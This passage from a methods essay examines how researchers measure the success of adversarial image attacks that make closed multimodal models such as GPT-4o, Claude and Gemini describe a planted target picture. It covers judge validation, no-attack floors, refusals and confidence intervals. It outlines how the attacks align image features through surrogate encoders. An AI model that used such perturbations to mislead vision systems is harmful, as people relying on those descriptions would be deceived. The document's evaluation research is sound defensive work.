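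AvgSim does put a ceiling on the success rate. Each success at threshold $\tau$ contributes at least $\tau$ to the sum of the scores, so

$$\text{ASR}(\tau) \le \frac{\text{AvgSim}}{\tau}$$

M-Attack's AvgSim of 0.10 on Claude 3.5 rules out a success rate above 20% at a threshold of 0.5. The actual rate was 6.0%. At the same threshold, an AvgSim of 0.50 is compatible with almost any success rate up to 100%, so it doesn't mean that half of the attacks succeeded.

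An improvement can also be much larger in one measure than in the other. In the comparison by Li, Xu and colleagues, FOA-Attack succeeds on Claude 3.5 about twice as often as M-Attack (7.3% against 3.5%), but its AvgSim is only 14% higher (0.1105 against 0.0970). On Gemini 2.0, its success rate is barely higher (50.4% against 49.2%), while its AvgSim is 9% higher (0.4504 against 0.4148). Most of the extra similarity on Gemini must come from pairs whose scores rose without crossing the 0.5 threshold.

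### Uneven steps on the judge's scale

Averaging scores assumes that equal differences in score mean equal differences in similarity, which may not hold for a judge model that follows written score bands. Moving a response from "unrelated" (0.0) to "same theme" (0.3) adds 0.3 to its score, but moving it from "same theme" to "same subject" (0.5) adds only 0.2, even though the later papers count the attack as a success once it reaches "same subject". The researchers chose these step sizes when they wrote the judge's instructions.

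The AvgSim ranking of attacks A and B depends on the score the instructions assign to "same theme". If that score were 0.2 instead of 0.3 and the judge otherwise behaved identically, A's AvgSim would fall to 0.16 and B would lead. At 0.4, A's AvgSim would be 0.32 and A would lead. The victim's responses are the same in each case. A success rate that requires the same subject avoids this problem if the evaluator keeps the threshold at the start of the "same subject" band, because the rate then depends only on the order of the bands.

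Changing the value of "same theme" would alter AnyAttack's AvgSim on GPT-4o much more than M-Attack's. If all responses in the 0.3 to 0.5 range score 0.3, they account for about 65% of AnyAttack's average but only 16% of M-Attack's. AvgSim is still useful for comparing attacks under the same judge and instructions, but saying that one attack is "twice as similar" as another has no clear meaning.

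### Why a successful untargeted attack has a low AvgSim

An untargeted attack succeeds when the response no longer resembles the description of the *source*, so a lower AvgSim is better for the attacker. If $\text{ASR}_u(\tau)$ is the share of pairs that score below $\tau$, the area identity becomes

$$\text{AvgSim}_u = 1 - \int_0^1 \text{ASR}_u(\tau)\, d\tau$$

Li, Xu and colleagues report both versions as AvgSim, though a stronger attack scores higher in the targeted test and lower in the untargeted one. MPCAttack's scores on GPT-5, 0.65 targeted and 0.05 untargeted, are therefore both strong. They write that MPCAttack has the highest AvgSim in both settings, but in their untargeted tables it has the lowest of six methods, averaging 0.12 over four closed victims. CoA has the highest untargeted average, 0.73, and succeeds on only 13.5% of pairs.

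A failed untargeted attack also has an AvgSim below 1, because two descriptions of nearly the same picture still differ in wording and in the details they include. CoA succeeded on 5.1% of pairs on GPT-5, and its AvgSim was 0.81. Successful pairs scored below 0.5, so the failed ones must have averaged between 0.82 and 0.85. When the reference texts were human captions from Flickr30K, CoA's AvgSim on GPT-5 was 0.64, with a success rate of 15.7%. A value of 0.64 could therefore indicate a moderately effective attack on one set of images and very little effect on another.

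### Scoring responses with a text encoder

The encoder text scores in the table come from Zhao and colleagues, who averaged them over five versions of CLIP. The scores cover six open victim models, on unattacked images and on images from two transfer attacks. One attack moves an image's features towards those of the target text. The other moves them towards those of a target image that a text-to-image model made from the same text.

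| Victim | Unattacked image | Matched to target text | Matched to target image |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 |

The left column is the baseline for the others. The target texts were chosen at random, so a correct description of an unattacked image should have little to do with them, yet the scores range from 0.39 to 0.46. The 0.476 for Img2Prompt is 0.015 higher than its score with no attack, though someone who saw only the 0.476 might think the attack had got nearly halfway to the target.

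One way to correct for this is to report the gain as a share of the largest possible gain. If $b$ is the score for unattacked images and $s$ the score after the attack, that share is $(s-b)/(1-b)$. For the image-matching attack, it is 55% on BLIP, 3% on Img2Prompt and 2% on LLaVA. The share is still measured against a score of 1, which two descriptions in different words can hardly reach.

The score without an attack also depends on the text encoder. For the same BLIP responses to unattacked images, it is 0.344 with CLIP's ViT-L/14 and 0.499 with its ViT-B/32, so raw scores from different text encoders aren't on the same scale.

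An encoder score has practical advantages over a judge. The encoder's weights can stay fixed for years, scoring costs very little, and the same texts always get the same score. But the scale has no bands with stated meanings, so it has no natural threshold for success. A text encoder may also miss differences that matter to a reader. Zhao and colleagues mention research suggesting that vision-language models may treat sentences as "bags-of-words", responding to which words occur but not much to how the words relate. An encoder with that weakness could give "a dog watching a sleeping child" and "a child watching a sleeping dog" almost the same score.

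### Does surrogate similarity predict transfer?

The evidence suggests that surrogate similarity is a poor guide for choosing between attack methods, although evaluators can compute it without sending any images to the victim model. A measure that predicted transfer well would let researchers develop attacks and test them on closed models only at the end.

Li, Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of matching the source and target images: whole image to whole image, parts of the source to the whole target, and parts to parts. Matching whole images gave the highest similarity between the whole images but the lowest success rate on MLLMs. They conclude that high similarity in the surrogate isn't the key factor in success, and that matching parts of the source helps prevent overfitting, in which an image is fitted to peculiarities of the surrogate that other models don't share.

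The plot compares only three methods. One of them, whole-image matching, directly maximises the plotted similarity, so it should rank first on that measure almost by construction. The informative finding is that its higher similarity did not lead to success, though this doesn't show that high similarity *harms* transfer.

The same paper's appendix sketches a proof that matching parts of images can reach a lower "alignment cost" than matching whole images, and infers that the resulting images are more potent. The plot doesn't formally contradict the proof, because the cost in the proof covers many parts of each image. But it does cast doubt on the inference that a lower cost in a surrogate makes images more potent on other models.

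An older comparison by Zhao and colleagues shows the same pattern on a larger scale. They measured how well each of 50,000 images matched its target sentence in the encoder they had attacked. In CLIP ViT-B/32, the average score was 0.142 for unattacked images and 0.313 for pictures generated from the target sentences. The attack that matched images to images reached 0.302, and the one that matched images to text reached 0.570. By this measure, the images from the image-to-text attack fit the target sentences far better than pictures made to illustrate them.

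On other models the order reversed, and the text-matching attack had the lower response score on all six victims in the table above. Zhao and colleagues also suspect overfitting. The text-matching scores for BLIP and BLIP-2 are identical for all five encoders, which looks like a copying error, so one of the six results may be wrong. The text-matching attack still scored lower on the other victims, though the differences on Img2Prompt and LLaVA are tiny.

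Similarity measured in a surrogate also can't predict how success will differ between victim models, because an image has the same similarity to its target whichever victim receives it. Jia and colleagues ran AttackVLM three times, each time with a different version of CLIP as its only surrogate. Images made on the version they call Laion succeeded on 39.7% of pairs against GPT-4o and 0.3% against Claude 3.5. With ViT-B/32, the rates were much closer, at 5.3% and 4.8%.

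Newer attacks rely less on whole-image similarity. FOA-Attack also matches smaller regions of the two images. In a test on 100 images, its success rate on GPT-4o fell from 81% to 78% without the whole-image term and to 76% without the regional one. Those differences are three and five images, too few to rank the terms, but the attack clearly doesn't depend on maximising whole-image cosine similarity. *DART*, a 2026 paper on another attack, raises the concern that maximising similarity to one target image can overfit that image. Its attack instead treats altered copies of each image as samples from a distribution and matches the distributions. That concern is a reason for the design, but it doesn't by itself show how strongly similarity and transfer are related.

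Within a single method, attack success may well rise with surrogate similarity. Li, Zhao and colleagues found that 200 extra optimisation steps improved M-Attack's results by about 10% on Gemini and Claude. The steps are meant to raise surrogate similarity, so similarity and success probably rose together, at least for a while. Higher similarity could therefore be a reasonable sign of progress while one attack runs, but a misleading way to compare two attacks. To test this directly, researchers could record the surrogate similarity and judge score for every pair, then calculate their correlation separately for each method and victim.

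### Unrelated images need not have a cosine of zero

A surrogate similarity of 0.6 sounds high, but its meaning depends on what unrelated images score in the same encoder. Suppose every image vector consists of a part $c$ that all images share and an individual part $u$, and that the individual parts of unrelated images are at right angles to each other and to $c$. If all individual parts have the same length, two unrelated images have a cosine of

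$$\frac{\|c\|^2}{\|c\|^2 + \|u\|^2}$$

If the shared and individual parts are equally long, two unrelated pictures have a cosine of 0.5. Real encoders are messier, but any shared component raises the cosine between unrelated pictures.

The size of the effect depends on what is being compared. Zhao and colleagues found that unattacked images paired with unrelated sentences scored between 0.04 and 0.14 across five image–text encoders, while two unrelated sentences scored around 0.4 on average. A score of 0.3 can therefore mean an excellent match between an image and a sentence, or no relation between two sentences.

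When comparing two images, the evaluator can compute the cosine similarity between each unaltered source and its target, and report it beside the value after the attack. This needs no queries to the victim model. Without this baseline, a final value of 0.60 could reflect a small increase from 0.55 or a large one from 0.10.

### What a held-out encoder can and cannot repair

Evaluating an adversarial image with the encoder used to make it is circular. The attack searches the permitted changes for one that raises $\cos(f(x'), f(x_t))$, so a high value mainly shows that the search worked.

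Measuring similarity with a held-out encoder $h$, which was not used to make the image, removes the most direct form of this circularity. The evaluator computes $\cos(h(x'), h(x_t))$ and compares its gain with the gain in $f$. If the similarity rises sharply in $f$ but hardly at all in $h$, the image has overfitted the surrogate. If it rises in both, the change to the image has at least some effect beyond the surrogate.

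The response scores of Zhao and colleagues give a rough idea of how this works with texts. Their query-based attack directly raises the encoder text score, and the same kind of score measures its success. On Img2Prompt, the attack raised the average score from 0.476 to 0.791, with an increase of about 0.30 or more on each of the five text encoders. If the attack had optimised only one encoder, the other four would be held out, and the gain would not be specific to one encoder. However, all five are versions of CLIP and may share the same weaknesses.

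That limitation matters for transfer tests too. M-Attack and FOA-Attack both use three versions of CLIP as surrogates, so a fourth version would be held out only in a narrow sense. DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, would be a more independent check on these two attacks, but not on MPCAttack, which uses it as a surrogate. An encoder used to compare several attacks can't be a surrogate for any of them, and it stops being held out if researchers keep adjusting an attack to improve its score in that encoder.

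Even an ideal held-out encoder is a different model from the victim. DINOv2 might embed an image close to the dogs while Claude describes a lighthouse, just as the Laion images worked on GPT-4o but failed on Claude 3.5. The encoder produces no text, so it can't show whether the victim would name the dogs, mention them beside the lighthouse, or call the picture blurry. Held-out similarity can help explain why an attack transfers badly, but determining whether it transferred requires the victim's responses.

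## Checking the judge and measuring the floor

A judge model scores the victim model's responses to produce a success rate, and the judge can make mistakes. Some responses would also count as successes even if nobody had altered the image. The success rate without an attack is the no-attack floor. Evaluators can measure both the judge's errors and the floor, often with responses they have already collected.

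### What "GPTScore" means in these papers

Several papers call the judge's score "GPTScore". Li, Zhao and colleagues cite a 2023 paper of that name by Fu and colleagues, but Fu's score is a different quantity. It measures how probable a text is according to a language model. If $h_t$ is the $t$-th token (a word or part of a word) and $c$ stands for the instructions and context, the score is

$$\sum_t w_t \log p(h_t \mid h_{<t}, c)$$

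where $w_t$ is the weight of each token. The evaluator reads off the probabilities, and the model never writes down a rating. The logarithm of a probability can't exceed zero, so a threshold of 0.3 or 0.5 would make no sense on this scale.

In transfer tests, the judge does write down a rating, so evidence that Fu's method agrees with people doesn't carry over to it.

The prompt hardly varies between papers. Li, Xu and colleagues reuse M-Attack's wording for MPCAttack. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) reuse it for IAU-FOA, the attack introduced in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, and count a score of at least 0.5 as a success. A flaw in the prompt would affect all of these papers, but they could also share one good validation study.

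The study would have to cover each judge model separately, because error rates measured on one may not hold for another. Yuan and colleagues use GPT-4o, as do Jia, Qin and colleagues, while Li, Xu and colleagues give the smaller GPT-4o-mini as their example of a judge.

Li, Zhao and colleagues manually reviewed 20% of GPT-4o's keyword outputs, which is the main human check in these papers, but they don't give an agreement rate with it. At 100 images per test, they checked about 20 responses for each combination of attack and victim, if they spread the review evenly. The review also doesn't validate the similarity scores, which come from a different prompt and determine the attack success rate.

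### Comparing the judge with people

To validate the similarity scores, an evaluator needs a sample of pairs that people have labelled without knowing the judge's scores:

1. Draw pairs from every score band. A purely random sample may contain very few successes. M-Attack succeeded on 3.5% of pairs on Claude 3.5 in the MPCAttack paper, so 200 random pairs would include about seven.
2. Remove the scores and the names of the attack and victim, and shuffle the pairs.
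3. Have two people decide independently whether the two texts describe the same main subject, and a third settle disagreements. Report how often the first two agreed, since a judge can hardly be expected to match people better than they match each other.
4. Show the labellers the target picture with the victim's response and ask whether the response describes it. If this answer differs from the one in step 3, the victim may have misdescribed the target, which the judge can't detect.

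The example below combines M-Attack's score distribution on GPT-4o, as inferred earlier from the published rates, with invented human labels.

| Judge score | Share of pairs | Labellers see the same subject (invented) | True successes, as a share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 13.2% | 0% | 0.0% |
| 0.3 | 25.4% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 21.5% | 70% | 15.1% |
| 0.7 | 16.5% | 95% | 15.7% |
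| 0.8 | 17.8% | 100% | 17.8% |
| 0.9 or above | 5.6% | 100% | 5.6% |
| Total | 100% | | 56.7% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the judge passes 61.4% of pairs, while the labellers find the target's subject in 56.7%. Both accept the same 54.1% of pairs, so the judge's *sensitivity* is about 95% (54.1/56.7) and its false-negative rate is 5%. Both reject the same 36.1%, so its *specificity* is 83% (36.1/43.3) and its false-positive rate is 17%.

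These rates depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, the specificity in this example falls to 30%, because the judge passes every pair in the 0.3 band and the labellers accept only a tenth of them. An evaluator who labels 50 pairs from each band also has to weight the results by each band's share of the full test, as in the last column.

Overall agreement is a poor summary. If an attack succeeds on only 3% of pairs, a judge that rejects everything agrees with the labellers on 97% of them, more than the 90% agreement in the example, so sensitivity and specificity have to be reported separately.

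### Repeated scores and a second judge

A judge can also give the same two texts different scores. To measure this, the evaluator can submit each pair several times, including in reverse order, and count how many pairs cross the success threshold between runs. Earlier reruns of M-Attack produced success rates within two points of the originals, but that doesn't show individual decisions are stable. If 5% of pairs change from success to failure and another 5% change the other way, the rate stays the same.

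A threshold of 0.5 may be especially unstable, since about a fifth of M-Attack's pairs on GPT-4o seem to score exactly 0.5. If the judge scores a pair 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 in three runs, the pair passes by majority vote but fails on the average, 0.43. The evaluator should therefore choose how to combine scores before looking at the results.

Running the judge repeatedly reveals only errors that vary between runs, so it won't expose a judge that always accepts a cat in place of a dog. A second judge from another company may catch such errors, and people can then label the pairs on which the two judges disagree. This seems particularly worthwhile when GPT-4o is both victim and judge, because it may score descriptions phrased like its own more leniently. Two judges can still make the same error, so their agreement doesn't replace the human labels.

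### Correcting a success rate for judge errors

Once sensitivity and specificity are known, the evaluator can correct the observed rate. Let $p$ be the true success rate, $q$ the observed rate, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity. The judge passes a share $Se$ of the true successes and wrongly passes a share $1-Sp$ of the failures:

$$q = Se \cdot p + (1-Sp)(1-p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives

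$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. The next table assumes a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90.

| Observed rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | Below zero |
| 10% | 0% |
| 15% | 5.9% |
| 30% | 23.5% |
| 50% | 47.1% |
| 75% | 76.5% |
| 95% | 100% |

False positives distort low success rates most because almost all pairs are failures, and the judge can wrongly pass any of them. With 6 true successes in 100 pairs, the judge passes about 6 of them and wrongly passes about 9 of the other 94, so most of the apparent successes are errors. At an observed rate of 67%, false positives and false negatives cancel out. The corrected rate of "below zero" means that the assumed error rates don't fit the test, or that the observed rate was low by chance.

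The correction also changes comparisons between attacks. An attack with an observed rate of 30% appears twice as successful as one with 15%, but after the correction it is four times as successful. Low rates are also very sensitive to the specificity. If it is 0.92 instead of 0.90, the 15% becomes 8.0%, and if it is 0.88, the 15% becomes 3.6%.

Assuming a specificity of 0.90 would be much too pessimistic for some published tests. In Li, Xu and colleagues' targeted test of four closed models, CoA succeeded on only 0.1% to 0.2% of pairs. If the judge had wrongly accepted 10% of failures, CoA's measured success rate would have been about 10%. The judge's specificity on these failures must therefore be around 0.998 or higher.

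But CoA's failures are probably easy to recognise, because most responses still describe the source. A stronger attack produces near misses, such as one dog on a beach when the target shows two dogs on a sofa, and the judge is more likely to accept those. Specificity measured on a weak attack may therefore overstate the judge's specificity on a strong one. Evaluators should sample failures from each attack whose success rate they want to correct.

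### Four ways to measure the floor

Even a perfect judge passes some pairs that the attack had nothing to do with. The source and target may both show a street with cars, for instance. Four controls measure different versions of this problem:

| Control | What the judge compares | What the pass rate shows |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered source | A description of the clean source and a description of the target | The floor for a targeted attack |
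| Second description | Two descriptions of the same clean source | The floor for an untargeted attack, from pairs scoring below the threshold |
| Random noise | A description of the source with random noise, and the usual reference text | Whether any change of this size would do |
| Exchanged targets | The response to an adversarial image and the target description from another pair | How often a response matches a target by chance |

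The unaltered-source control needs only one more judge score per pair in the procedure Li, Xu and colleagues describe, because the victim model already describes the source, the target and the adversarial image. Exchanging the targets also needs no new victim responses. Yet the main tables for M-Attack, MPCAttack, FRA-Attack and IAU-FOA list only attacks, with no row for clean images.

Random noise needs more care, because two changes with the same perturbation budget can differ in average size. Li, Zhao and colleagues report a mean change per pixel value of 0.030 for M-Attack and 0.059 for SSA-CWA, the Bard study's method, under a budget of 16/255, or 0.063. Noise drawn evenly between −16 and +16 has a mean size of about 0.031, which matches M-Attack well but is only about half that of SSA-CWA. Noise that moves every value by nearly 16 would be a fairer comparison for SSA-CWA. An evaluator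 could also shuffle an attack's own pixel changes to random positions, which keeps their sizes exactly.

The supplement to the MPCAttack paper has a "noisy" test that appears to add noise to images that are already adversarial. MPCAttack's average targeted rate on four open models drops from 63.3% without the added noise to 50.9% with it. This comparison shows how well the attack survives noise, but it doesn't show how noise affects a clean image.

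Without these controls, readers can still roughly estimate the floor from published results. AttackVLM, an early and weak attack, matches at least one keyword for 8% of images on GPT-4o at budgets of 4, 8 and 16. A real effect should grow with the budget, so the 8% is probably mostly chance. On Claude 3.5, AttackVLM's rate is 4% to 6%, so M-Attack's 5% at a budget of 4 is no evidence that M-Attack had any effect.

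The floor probably also differs between victims. At a threshold of 0.5, the weak attacks succeed 9% to 16% of the time on Gemma 3 27B, compared with 0% to 2% on the other victims. If most of the weak attacks' success rate on Gemma is floor, M-Attack's 18.9% there is barely above it. Yuan and colleagues note that all methods have relatively low success rates on Gemma, but that is true only of the strong attacks.

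If a share $f$ of pairs would pass anyway, and the attack works equally often on the pairs that would pass and those that wouldn't, the share of pairs on which it really works is

$$\frac{r-f}{1-f}$$

where $r$ is the observed success rate. This is the earlier correction with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of $1-f$. For M-Attack on Gemma, a floor of 9% leaves 11%, and a floor of 16% leaves 3%. With a clean control for every pair, the evaluator can skip the formula and report how often the attack succeeds on pairs that failed the control.

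### A weak attack that "succeeds" on a third of images

The case for a clean control is strongest in untargeted tests, where a response succeeds by not resembling the source's description. Li, Xu and colleagues report these untargeted rates for the two weakest attacks and for their own:

| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 7.4% | 5.1% | 5.5% | 36.1% |
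| AnyAttack | 13.4% | 7.6% | 12.2% | 42.2% |
| MPCAttack | 98.7% | 99.2% | 97.6% | 66.7% |

Claude 3.5 is the hardest of the four victims for MPCAttack and by far the easiest for CoA, possibly because its descriptions vary more. With a limit of 20 words, Claude might mention the lighthouse in one answer and the stormy sky in the next, and the judge could score the two below 0.5.

Any visible noise might also make Claude 3.5's descriptions vague or wrong, or CoA might have a real effect on this model that it lacks on the others. The controls would distinguish these explanations. If two descriptions of the same clean image differ about 36% of the time, CoA has probably done nothing. If clean descriptions rarely differ but random noise produces a rate near 36%, the noise explains the result. If both rates are low, the effect comes from CoA.

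The Flickr30K results make it less likely that variation between Claude's own descriptions is the whole explanation. The reference texts in that test are human captions, and CoA still succeeds on 51.4% of comparisons on Claude 3.5, compared with 15% to 20% on the other closed models. However, Claude may describe pictures differently from people, which would raise the measured success rate on Claude even for clean images.

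A separate test on the MME dataset supports the same conclusion without using a judge. Li, Xu and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions whose correct answer for the original image was "yes". M-Attack's untargeted success rate was 59.6% on Claude 3.5 and 32% to 41% on the other three closed models. The floor for this test is each model's error rate on the clean images, which the evaluator could measure by asking the same questions about them.

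The size of the floor can greatly change what a success rate means. If Claude 3.5's clean floor were as high as CoA's 36.1%, MPCAttack's 66.7% would mean a real effect on about 48% of images. The same adjustment barely changes MPCAttack's 99.2% on GPT-5. On Flickr30K, M-Attack's untargeted rate on Claude 3.5 is 51.6%, almost the same as CoA's 51.4%. M-Attack may therefore do no better there than an attack that barely works elsewhere, so the 51.6% may not mean that it fools Claude half the time.

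The published Flickr30K rates for closed models all differ by multiples of 0.02 percentage points, which suggests that the evaluators compared each of 1,000 responses with all five captions of the photograph, making 5,000 scores. As another control, they could have the judge compare the five captions with each other. If two people's captions of the same photograph often score below 0.5, the untargeted floor is high even before any model is tested.

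### Pairs that were similar from the start

Some source and target images already resemble each other, which could make an attack easier or raise the floor. Jia, Qin and colleagues compared the CLIP similarity of the clean source and target images in successful and failed IAU-FOA attacks. On all 12 victim models, average similarity was higher for successful pairs (0.474 to 0.478) than for failed pairs (0.462 to 0.470). They caution that this association doesn't establish that greater similarity causes higher success, because they grouped the pairs by outcome after the evaluation.

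The gap is small, between 0.004 and 0.015 depending on the victim. All 12 victims received the same 1,000 pairs, so they aren't 12 independent confirmations. If some pairs are easy for reasons unrelated to similarity, they may be easy for every victim. The comparison gives only averages, and a reader would need the spread within each group to judge how distinct the groups are.

The floor probably explains little of the gap. In the same study, CoA succeeded on at most two of the 1,000 pairs for each of six commercial models, so few pairs can have passed because the source already matched the target. Even if two such pairs had a similarity of 1, they would raise the successful group's average by less than 0.002. It seems more plausible that a related source helps an imperfect attack pass the threshold. If the source shows a cat on a chair and the target shows dogs on a sofa, the attack has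 to change less of the description than if the images were unrelated.

Evaluators can test this by choosing source–target pairs before the attack. They could sort the pairs into bands by similarity, attack the same number in each band and compare the success rates. Pairing each source with both a similar and a dissimilar target would be better still, because some sources may be easier to alter than others.

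The choice of images can also shift the floor. CoA's targeted rate is 1.6% to 1.9% on Flickr30K, around ten times its rate on the usual images. Flickr30K contains many pictures of people in everyday situations, so unrelated pairs more often share a subject, although the human-written captions could also raise the rate. Li, Xu and colleagues paired these images by taking the targets in reverse order. If both lists contain the same 1,000 images, each pair occurs twice, with source and target swapped, so a pair that starts out similar affects two results.

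### Refusals, empty answers and vague answers

A response that names neither the source nor the target can still change the success rate. The vague descriptions that Li, Zhao and colleagues found among failed attacks, such as "blurry" or "abstract", are much more common on some victims than on others:

| Victim | SSA-CWA | AnyAttack | AttackVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 75% | 76% | 45% |
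| Claude 3.5 | 29% | 13% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 13% | 6% |

These are shares of the failures, so they have to be combined with the success rates. AnyAttack succeeded on 48% of images on Gemini 2.0 at a threshold of 0.3. If the vague answers come from the same 100 images, about 40 responses were vague and 12 failed in some other way. An untargeted rule that counts vague answers as wrong would raise the rate from 48% to at least 88%. On GPT-4o, the same calculation gives about 8 vague responses and raises the rate only from 42% to 50%.

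Searching for words like "blurry" can mislabel specific answers as vague. In an example from the MPCAttack supplement, Gemini 2.5 Flash describes a "pixelated, blurry image" of a wooden bench in a garden. The target image shows the same scene, so the response is a targeted success despite the remark about image quality. A response should count as vague only if it names no recognisable subject.

Refusals can mislead the judge. If the victim refuses to describe both the target and the adversarial image, the two refusals may be almost identical, and the judge could score them near 1.0. In an untargeted test, a similar match between refusals for the clean and adversarial images would count as a failed attack. The evaluator should check for refusals before the judge scores anything. When the victim refuses to describe a clean image, the evaluator should exclude that pair for every attack because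 it has no valid reference text.

Refusals of the adversarial image belong in the denominator of the success rate. Suppose an attack on 100 pairs produces 30 target descriptions and 40 refusals. The success rate is 30% over all pairs and 50% over the 60 pairs that got an answer. The 30% rate measures how often an attacker would get the planted description. Leaving out refusals inflates the rate for attacks that trigger them. The Bard study reported its rejections separately, so readers can calculate either rate.

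Empty answers are often technical failures, such as a timeout, and the evaluator should set the number of retries in advance. A few missing answers can change the denominator of a success rate without anyone noticing. Yuan and colleagues tested the weak attacks on 100 pairs, so every success rate should be a whole percentage, but two of the rates on Gemini 2.5 Flash at a threshold of 0.3 are 7.1% and 5.1%. These fit 7 and 5 successes out of 98 or 99 pairs, so one or two responses were probably missing from each test.

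Results for an untargeted attack are best reported as separate rates for wrong descriptions, vague answers and refusals. A confident but wrong description can mislead someone who relies on the model, whereas "I can't make out this image" at least tells them that something is wrong. Scoring the random-noise control in the same categories would show how many of the vague answers and refusals noise alone produces.

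## How many image pairs are enough

A test covers only a sample of the image pairs an attacker could use, and another sample would give a somewhat different success rate. This chance error shrinks as the number of pairs grows. Many published rates for closed models come from just 100 pairs, where chance can easily shift a result by several percentage points. Testing more pairs does not correct the distortion caused by a lenient judge or a high no-attack floor.

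### Why papers use 100 images

Papers that stop at 100 images mostly cite precedent, labelling work or computing load rather than the cost of queries, although each extra image means another query for every attack and victim. Li, Zhao and colleagues followed the Bard study in sampling 100 images, and they call labelling keywords for 1,000 labour-intensive. Yuan and colleagues mention computing load, having tried more than two dozen variants of FRA-Attack's settings, each of which needs its own adversarial images. One set of 1,000 takes them three hours on four high-end graphics processors. FOA-Attack seems slower, as Jia and colleagues report 217 minutes for its default version in a test on 100 images. At that speed, 1,000 would take about 36 hours.

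Small samples are most common in keyword scores and in tests of a method's components, though Jia's team also used 100 images to test reasoning models.

### The interval around one success rate

Suppose an attack would succeed on a share $p$ of all possible pairs. Over $n$ independently drawn pairs, the measured rate varies around $p$ with a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

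With 100 image pairs, the standard error of the measured attack success rate is 4.9 percentage points if the true rate $p$ is 60% and 2.2 points if it is 95%. Testing ten times as many pairs makes the standard error only about three times smaller.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error with every score. He takes 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score as a 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. For M-Attack's 95 successes in 100 on GPT-4o, the interval is 90.7% to 99.3%.

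The method works badly near 0% and 100%. AnyAttack succeeded on 1 of 100 pairs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so its interval would run from −1% to 3%. With no successes, the interval would have no width, which would imply certainty that the attack never works. The author checklist in *AHELM* (2025), a paper on evaluating audio-language models, warns against symmetric error bars that produce impossible values such as negative rates. Miller's formula relies on the central limit theorem, which needs a large number of questions, and 100 pairs are too few when only one succeeds.

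The Wilson interval avoids these problems. It contains every value of $p$ for which the observed rate $\hat p$ would lie within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error comes from $p$ itself and not from $\hat p$. Solving for $p$ gives

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

| Test | Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
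|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, threshold 0.5 | 1 of 100 | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| M-Attack on GPT-4o, threshold 0.5 | 73 of 100 | 64% to 81% |
| FOA-Attack on GPT-4o, threshold 0.5 | 81 of 100 | 72% to 87% |
| M-Attack on GPT-4o, threshold 0.3 | 95 of 100 | 89% to 98% |
| M-Attack on GPT-4o, threshold 0.5 | 603 of 1,000 | 57% to 63% |
| M-Attack on GPT-4o, threshold 0.3 | 868 of 1,000 | 85% to 89% |

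The title of the M-Attack paper claims a success rate above 90% on GPT-4o. The 100-image result is compatible with that claim, but the interval from 1,000 images is entirely below 90%.

When an attack never succeeds in a test, the useful number is an upper bound on its true success rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of 0 successes in 100 pairs is $(1-p)^{100}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 3%, so true rates above 3% are hard to reconcile with the result. (The Wilson interval goes up to 3.7% because it splits the 5% between both ends.) For $n$ pairs the bound is about $3/n$, so 0 successes in 1,000 would rule out rates above roughly 0.3%. Yuan and colleagues report 0% for many combinations of weak attack and victim model, each from about 100 pairs. These entries don't mean that the attack never works, because an attack that works on 2% of images would still score 0 of 100 about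 13% of the time.

### The same attacks on 100 and 1,000 images

Two of the papers tested some attacks on both 100 and 1,000 images. The upper six rows come from Li, Zhao and colleagues, and the lower four come from Jia and colleagues.

| Attack and victim | Threshold | 100 images | 1,000 images | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, GPT-4o | 0.3 | 95% | 86.8% | 2.6 |
| M-Attack, Gemini 2.0 | 0.3 | 78% | 76.3% | 0.4 |
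| M-Attack, Claude 3.5 | 0.3 | 29% | 19.4% | 2.6 |
| AnyAttack, GPT-4o | 0.3 | 42% | 41.9% | 0.0 |
| AnyAttack, Gemini 2.0 | 0.3 | 48% | 31.4% | 3.8 |
| AnyAttack, Claude 3.5 | 0.3 | 23% | 21.1% | 0.5 |
| M-Attack, GPT-4o | 0.5 | 73% | 60.3% | 2.7 |
| M-Attack, Claude 3.5 | 0.5 | 10% | 6.0% | 1.8 |
| FOA-Attack, GPT-4o | 0.5 | 81% | 75.1% | 1.4 |
| FOA-Attack, Claude 3.5 | 0.5 | 16% | 11.9% | 1.3 |

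The last column assumes that the 100 images are a random draw from the 1,000. If $P$ is the rate over all $N = 1{,}000$ images, the standard error for a draw of $n = 100$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

For M-Attack on GPT-4o, the results on 100 and 1,000 images differ by 8.2 points at a threshold of 0.3, with a standard error of 3.2 points. At 0.5, they differ by 12.7 points, with a standard error of 4.6. If the 100 images were drawn at random from the 1,000, a gap this large would occur only about once in a hundred draws. If the 100 images lie outside the 1,000, the gaps are still about 2.4 and 2.5 standard errors.

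All ten rates are higher on 100 images, but they aren't ten independent results, because the tests within each paper probably share their 100 images. There are several possible explanations:

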